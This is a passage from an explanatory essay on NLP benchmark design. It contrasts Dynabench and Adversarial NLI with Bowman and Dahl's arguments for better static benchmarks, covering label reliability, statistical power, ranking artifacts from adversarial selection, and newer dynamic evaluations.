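Kiela and colleagues took these rates as proof that language processing was far from solved. They warned against comparing the tasks with one another, because the models and the writing tools differed. They also don't explain how the NLI figure relates to the rates from Adversarial NLI's three rounds, so those can't be compared either. The rate depends as much on the people as on the model, since skilled or persistent writers will push it up. It measures how a model performs against someone trying to break it, so it could be high for a model that seldom fails in ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted systems in critical roles to cope with the worst case and found the average case much less interesting.

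### The objections its makers raised

The Dynabench paper raises most of the obvious objections itself and concedes several. One is that people trying to fool a model may write sentences that nobody would otherwise write. Kiela and colleagues call this a real risk and point to question answering, where models trained only on adversarial examples had done worse on ordinary ones. Models trained on both kinds did not lose performance on ordinary examples. Their answer was to collect natural examples as well, so that tests would cover both average and worst cases.

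Writers might also concentrate so heavily on one model's weakness that the next model, trained on their examples, loses abilities that earlier models had. The field could then keep fixing and reintroducing the same weaknesses while appearing to advance. Kiela and colleagues therefore wanted to keep using old rounds and good static tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They compared this to software testing, where it would be foolish to discard old tests after writing new ones. Their proposal is less radical than the name Dynabench suggests, because it depends on people continuing to use each finished round as a static benchmark.

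A related worry is that examples chosen to defeat current models may be a poor test of future ones. Kiela and colleagues accept this criticism. They hoped that a mixture of several kinds of model would represent future ones, but said they had no guarantee that it would.

If the test keeps changing, scores from different years are hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues replied that machine translation researchers already used new test sets every year. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which Williams co-authored, gave a better answer later the same year. It added a system to which researchers upload the model itself instead of its answers. The platform can then run an old model on new data, and every model takes the same tests on the same hardware.

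Dynaboard also ranks models on more than accuracy. Its overall score, the Dynascore, adds up performance, speed, memory saved, fairness and robustness after converting them all into points of performance:

Dynascore = Σ w × (M / r)

For each measure, M is the model's result, w is the weight and r is how much of that measure models trade, on average, for one point of performance. If models use an average of half a gigabyte more memory for each extra point, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. Performance carries half the weight by default, but users can change the weights. Because r depends on which models are on the list, a model's Dynascore can change when someone adds a new one, so Dynascores can't be compared over time the way accuracy figures can.

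The last major objection was cost. An example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MultiNLI and $0.50 for SNLI. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improved, because more attempts to fool them would fail. They called the method a research bet that would be worthwhile if the harder datasets lasted longer.

### From moving target to fixed test

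Dynabench grew quickly at first. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) described a tool that let researchers set up a new task with a short configuration file, though an administrator still had to approve it. Setting up a task had previously taken months of programming. By then the platform had 24 tasks, 5,595 crowdworkers and 559,229 examples. Some of its uses had little to do with fooling models. For example, a translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used Dynabench only to score the entries.

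In April 2022 Williams told Potts and Alic that Dynabench was moving to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium funded by several companies, partly so that Meta's rules would not restrict who could use it. MLCommons announced a working group to develop the platform further and planned to use it for contests on dataset quality. The original code repository of Kiela and colleagues now directs contributors to MLCommons.

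The fourth round of Adversarial NLI has had less visible success. Kiela and colleagues announced in 2021 that collection had begun, using two models of different designs as targets so that the examples would be less closely tied to either. They reported a total for NLI that was only about a thousand examples larger than the first three rounds combined. A year later Williams said that Yixin Nie was working on the round and that she hoped he could share it shortly. Studies from 2024 and 2026 still use round three as the hard test. In practice, researchers now reuse Adversarial NLI on each new model as a fixed dataset, the kind of benchmark its makers had set out to replace.

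In the same interview, Williams recalled that the best scores were in the "high seventies-ish", which looks too high for the dataset as a whole. DeBERTa, the top model on the Dynaboard NLI list in 2021, averaged 69.54 over six test sets. Three of these were the SNLI and MultiNLI tests, on which such models score about 90. If all six counted equally, DeBERTa averaged a little under 50 on the other three, the adversarial rounds. Her figure would fit round one better, where RoBERTa had already reached 73.8% in 2019.

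Later models have done better on round three, the hardest, than GPT-3, which barely beat chance in 2020. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on it. The best, including Llama 3.1 405B, stayed below 70%, even with several worked examples in the prompt. All six were base models, which had not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they picked an answer without reasoning first. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, November 2026), a study of how best to choose worked examples for a prompt, tested six small open models on round three. The best result was 66.84 for Gemma 3 27B, on a measure that averages performance over the three labels. Scores for leading models are scarce because developers rarely report NLI results. Madaan and colleagues found that, of the major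 releases up to 2024, only GPT-3's included NLI results.

These figures suggest that Adversarial NLI stayed useful longer than MultiNLI, as intended. Models neared the ceiling on MultiNLI within about two years, while round three of Adversarial NLI still separated strong models from weaker ones after five.

Bad labels probably don't explain much of the remaining gap on Adversarial NLI. The expert working with Williams disagreed with 2% to 3% of the labels and thought about 3% of the examples were ambiguous. The writers and checkers agreed about as well as people had on SNLI, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.68 to 0.72, against 0.70 for SNLI. Both results make the labels look somewhat more reliable than they are, because the expert could see the official labels and the kappa covers only examples that had passed the check. Madaan and colleagues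 examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's "errors" on MultiNLI and found that people could reasonably disagree about every answer. That supports the view that MultiNLI is saturated, but they did not do the same check on Adversarial NLI.

A few labels have also gone out of date. One context describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that shares its name with the 1978 original. The hypothesis, "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", is labeled an entailment because it was written in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that answers "contradiction" based on the current date is marked wrong.

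The published scores on round three come from models well behind the best of 2026. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026) in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

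## Bowman and Dahl's case for better static benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept most of the case against existing benchmarks. They call evaluation "broken" because unreliable systems score so highly on standard tests that better ones have little room to show improvement. For example, the makers of SuperGLUE had to leave out most of the tasks researchers submitted in 2019, since BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Bowman, who built MultiNLI with Williams, and Dahl, a researcher at Google, also agree that high-scoring models fail simple examples. But they think that researchers can fix these faults within ordinary static benchmarks and that adversarial data collection only hides them.

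### Four criteria for a good benchmark

Bowman and Dahl distinguish a task, such as answering questions about a text, from a benchmark, which represents the task with particular texts, questions and a scoring rule. They believed no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four of their criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A clearly better score means that the model is better at the task | Combine the variety of crowdworkers' writing with experts' corrections |
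| Reliable labels | The official answers are right, and the scoring allows for real ambiguity | Collect several labels per example, then drop the ambiguous ones or ask models to predict how people's answers divide |
| Statistical power | The test can detect any difference between models that matters | Estimate how many examples this takes, and pay for them |
| Disincentives for biased models | A prejudiced model doesn't outscore an otherwise equal one | Run separate bias tests alongside the main test |

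Bowman and Dahl knew of no simple way to check whether a benchmark is valid. At a minimum, a valid test covers the full range of language in its domain, exercises every skill the task needs, and has so few artifacts that a model can't get near human scores without those skills. The usual sources of examples all make this hard. Natural text mixes language skill with factual knowledge, experts favour phenomena they already study, and crowdworkers write easy, repetitive examples. One promising approach was to involve linguists in the crowdsourcing. Paying bonuses for examples that avoided overused words improved the data in OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset.

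Ambiguous labels can make a model look better than people. When asked whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich", each person answers from their own idea of a sandwich, while a trained model can learn which answer most annotators give. The model may score higher than every individual annotator without understanding the sentence any better. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the examples from several entailment datasets.

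For bias, the main obstacle is getting researchers to report results. SuperGLUE required them to run a gender bias test before they could see their other scores, but most papers left the bias result out.

### How many examples a test needs

Part of any difference between two models' scores is due to chance in which questions the test contains. This chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes 5% of a model's errors, as does a rise from 80% to 81%, but it is a tenth of the size. Detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions, because the chance variation must be ten times smaller. Bowman and Dahl base this estimate on *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020).

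The estimate assumes that the two pairs of models disagree equally often, as a standard approximation makes clear:

n ≈ 7.85 × d / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in accuracy between two models, d is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and n is the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the usual 5% significance level. If d is 3% for both pairs, n rises from about 2,400 to about 240,000. But models that are 98% accurate make few errors, so d is likely to be smaller for them. If d is 10% for the weaker pair and 1% for the stronger one, n rises only tenfold, from 7,850 to 78,500. A hundredfold increase is therefore probably an overestimate.

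Detecting small gains still takes many examples. Card and colleagues estimated that MultiNLI's matched test set, with 9,796 examples, could reliably detect gains of 0.67 points over the best model of 2020, and that a set of 390,965 question pairs could detect gains of 0.11 points. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Bowman said a test would need more than 100,000 examples to remain useful once models score above 98%. Bowman and Dahl calculated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. Harder questions would reduce the cost, because models would be further from the ceiling and the differences worth detecting would be larger.

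### Why a model's failures make a poor test

Adversarial collection makes a benchmark harder by gathering examples that current models fail. Bowman and Dahl object that such examples are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A model can fail an example that is ambiguous, wrongly labeled or irrelevant to the task, and a good test can also include skills that current models have mastered but a later model might lack.

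Selecting failures can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A fails 100 of 1,000 questions, and those 100 become the test.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 questions | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100, none shared with A | 90% | 100% |
| C | 50, all shared with A | 95% | 50% |

B outranks C, though C is the better model. B is no better than A but gets a perfect score, because the test contains none of the questions that B fails. Bowman and Dahl feared that such a test would reward researchers for making models different from A instead of better, for instance by avoiding A's training data.

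Real models share many of their errors, so the distortion should be milder in practice. Nie and colleagues' results on Adversarial NLI show some distortion. XLNet beat RoBERTa, the model that writers tried to fool in rounds two and three, by 55.1% to 53.7% over all three rounds, although it trailed on MultiNLI by 89.6% to 91.0%. The 53.7% may be a mistake, because RoBERTa's scores on the three rounds average 55.0% when weighted by the number of examples. That would make the overall result a near tie. The results for each round are more informative. RoBERTa led by 6.2 points on round one, which consists of BERT's errors, and trailed by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa. With only 1,000 or 1,200 examples per round, the 1.8-point gap could easily be luck.

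The reversal is clearer with BERT and RoBERTa. When both had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored about four points higher on MultiNLI. It was also far ahead on round one, where BERT scored zero by design. On round three, BERT scored 28.8% and RoBERTa 22.1%. The ranking depended on which model's errors the test contained, though both round-three scores were worse than guessing.

Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, looked for the same effect on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from an existing dataset, instead of asking people to write examples. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a target model's internal representations and deletes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right. They did this with 18 target models on four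 datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, then ranked all 18 models on each filtered test.

Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest target. The rankings changed with the choice of target, and almost every model fell several places when it was the target, except the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. On the two NLI datasets, filtering with stronger targets also left more of the examples on which the original annotators had disagreed.

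Some of this instability is probably due to chance. On the hardest MultiNLI tests, every model scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could change the order. On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But chance doesn't explain why the target model kept falling. It is less certain whether human writers cause an equally large bias. Phang and colleagues saw signs of it in Adversarial NLI and in a question-answering dataset, but thought two datasets were too few for a strong conclusion. They did not rule out adversarial tests.

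### What a low score means

In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, the slides for a later talk, Bowman calls these predictable distortions ranking artifacts. Bowman also makes the stronger claim that the absolute score on such a test is "meaningless as a measure of model performance". A model scores zero on a test made of its own errors whether it fails half of all questions or one in a million. A person would likewise score 0% at understanding language on a test made of their own mistakes and debatable judgements.

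"Meaningless" is a little too strong. In the example above, C's score of 50% shows that it avoids half of A's errors, but not how often C fails in general, which also depends on how many errors A made and whether C makes new ones.

Bowman's larger worry is underclaiming, or saying that models are less capable than the evidence shows. Readers underclaim when they treat a low adversarial score as a measure of the state of the art. The slides give three reasons why this is dangerous. It is bad science. It gives companies that notice their systems work better than researchers say a reason to ignore researchers' other warnings. It also delays preparation for systems that work very well, which could cause mass unemployment or catastrophe. Kiela and colleagues risked underclaiming when they took Dynabench's error rates as proof that language processing was far from solved.

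### More models and more rounds

The Dynabench team's reply was to use several kinds of model as targets. If the test in the example contains every question that A or B fails, it has 200 questions. A and B score 50% each and C scores 75%, so C rightly comes first. But a new model D that fails 100 questions, none of which A or B fails, would score 100%. Using several targets makes the comparison among them fairer, but a new model can still get an undeserved score. Kiela and colleagues thought the problem was not yet serious, because different models' results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically.

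Bowman and Dahl also propose keeping every round and adding good static tests, which would restore many of the questions that A can answer. With all 1,000 questions back in the test, C would win by 95% to 90%. The reply works only if somebody builds those static tests.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied much longer collection in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on ten passages and gathered 11,000 hypotheses in each of three ways: from writers who saw no model, from writers who faced the same model throughout, and from writers who faced a model retrained after every round. For the first four rounds, training on the examples written without a model gave the best results. By the end, training on the examples written against the retrained model led to 26% fewer errors than training on those written without one. The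 model trained on these adversarial examples reached 84.4% accuracy, against 93.2% for people.

Bowman and Dahl had warned that adversarial selection tends to make a dataset less diverse. In this experiment, the adversarial examples had more varied wording and fewer artifacts. But they didn't help models on HANS or MultiNLI's mismatched test set, and each cost about twice as much.

The experiment is good evidence for adversarial training data but much weaker evidence for adversarial tests. Wallace and colleagues kept verified examples whether or not they had fooled the model, so their data wasn't limited to the model's errors. They also measured progress on a fixed test much like the ones Bowman recommends, with about 1,000 examples that NLI researchers had written without a model in the loop.

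In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether repeated rounds must keep producing better models. They assumed that writers find all of a model's errors, and that each new model errs on only a small share ε of its current data. Each round's data mixes the original data with the errors from every earlier round. If the original data is close enough to the real task, a majority vote of the first three models has an error rate on the order of ε², which is around 1%, up to a constant factor, when ε is 10%.

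Further rounds may bring no improvement, because for any number of rounds there are possible cases in which the error rate never falls below ε²/8. Every round is kept, so each becomes a smaller part of the mixture as rounds accumulate, and a new model can stay within its allowance of errors while failing on examples that an earlier model got right. This is a worst case, but errors also levelled off above zero when Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and on a set of small images. Their simulations only reweighted existing examples, whereas human writers can invent new ones.

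Their result about bad labels applies more directly to tests. If some examples have random labels, adversarial rounds concentrate on them, because no model can predict them. Even one round can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have the wrong official answer, and a model gets 40 of the other 980 wrong. If it gives the true answer to the 20, those count as errors too, and a test made from its 60 errors has the wrong official answer for a third of its questions. Nie and colleagues guarded against this by having other people check every error.

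### Where the two sides agree

Bowman accepts adversarial collection for gathering training data, analysing how models behave and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. The slides recommend using it to find out what to test, and cite Williams's sorting of Adversarial NLI by type of inference as an example. Careful workers would then write a representative sample of those cases and check it thoroughly. Bowman thinks such a test can be fairly small, partly because choosing a model's training settings by trial and error now matters much less. It also doesn't need a large accompanying training set, since models now come pretrained on large amounts of text.

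Bowman and Dahl also accept adversarial competitions, in which people try to write valid examples that defeat each of several systems, and the organisers compare how hard each system is to defeat. Dynabench's live error rate is similar, because it counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. If people tried all 1,000 questions from the earlier example on each model, they would find 100 errors each from A and B and 50 from C, which ranks the models correctly. The comparison would be fair only if equally skilled people tried equally hard against every model. Adversarial NLI's stored test sets contain only the successful attempts, so they don't show how hard each model was to defeat. Bowman rejects these test sets as benchmarks.

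### What evaluators use now

Fixed tests remained the norm in 2025 and 2026. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, a usage count of 57. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems updated in numbered versions, each have a count of 56.

Humanity's Last Exam combines the two approaches, as a fixed test whose makers screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer. Such screening tends to concentrate label errors like those found in the test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cites a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) applies Bowman and Dahl's remedy of more reliable labels by rechecking the questions and recording which are correct,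 revised or still uncertain.

Researchers have adopted the other criteria unevenly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% came with some evidence of validity, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. At least 27% drew some of their examples from whatever data was easy to get.

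Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Tests curated by experts lasted longer, which supports Bowman and Dahl. Hiding the test data made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data. The finding that nearly half were saturated depends on a cautious assumption about luck, which treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. With that assumption, a spread of 2.5 points among the five best models counts as high saturation if the top scores are near 90%, although 10,000 questions can detect much smaller gaps. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

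Many newer dynamic benchmarks replace the human adversary with a program. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a 2026 conference paper, argues for generating new questions at every evaluation, so that no model can have memorised them. Part of its evidence is that MMLU scores fall when the answer choices are reordered, but guessing accounts for much of that fall. According to *QuickScope* (2026), the greatest advantage of dynamic tests is in finding a model's weak spots, a use close to one Bowman accepts. *StressEval* (2026) warns, much as Bowman and Dahl do, that without strict controls, generated questions can become unanswerable or spurious.

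A dynamic test also needs evidence that it measures the right thing. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) reports that results on its survival-game test were nearly unrelated to static scores, and treats this as a reason to use both. But by the standard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of the same ability should agree to some degree. Disagreement could mean that the new test measures a neglected ability, or that it measures no specific ability.

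Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) propose a compromise in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They calibrated a bank of questions on nine reference models, and their method then searches for questions that a given model answers correctly about half the time. Models get different questions, but a shared scale of difficulty makes their results comparable. In the three-model example, B would have to answer questions that are hard for B, so it could no longer get a perfect score just because it fails different questions from A.

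Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, doubt that any of these tests is enough for decisions about real use. They cite Bowman and Dahl on the limits of static benchmarks, and note that companies and governments still rely on such tests when releasing, marketing, buying and regulating AI systems. They want evaluators to monitor systems after release and use what they learn to correct the earlier tests, as drug regulators do with reports of side effects. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with the systems.
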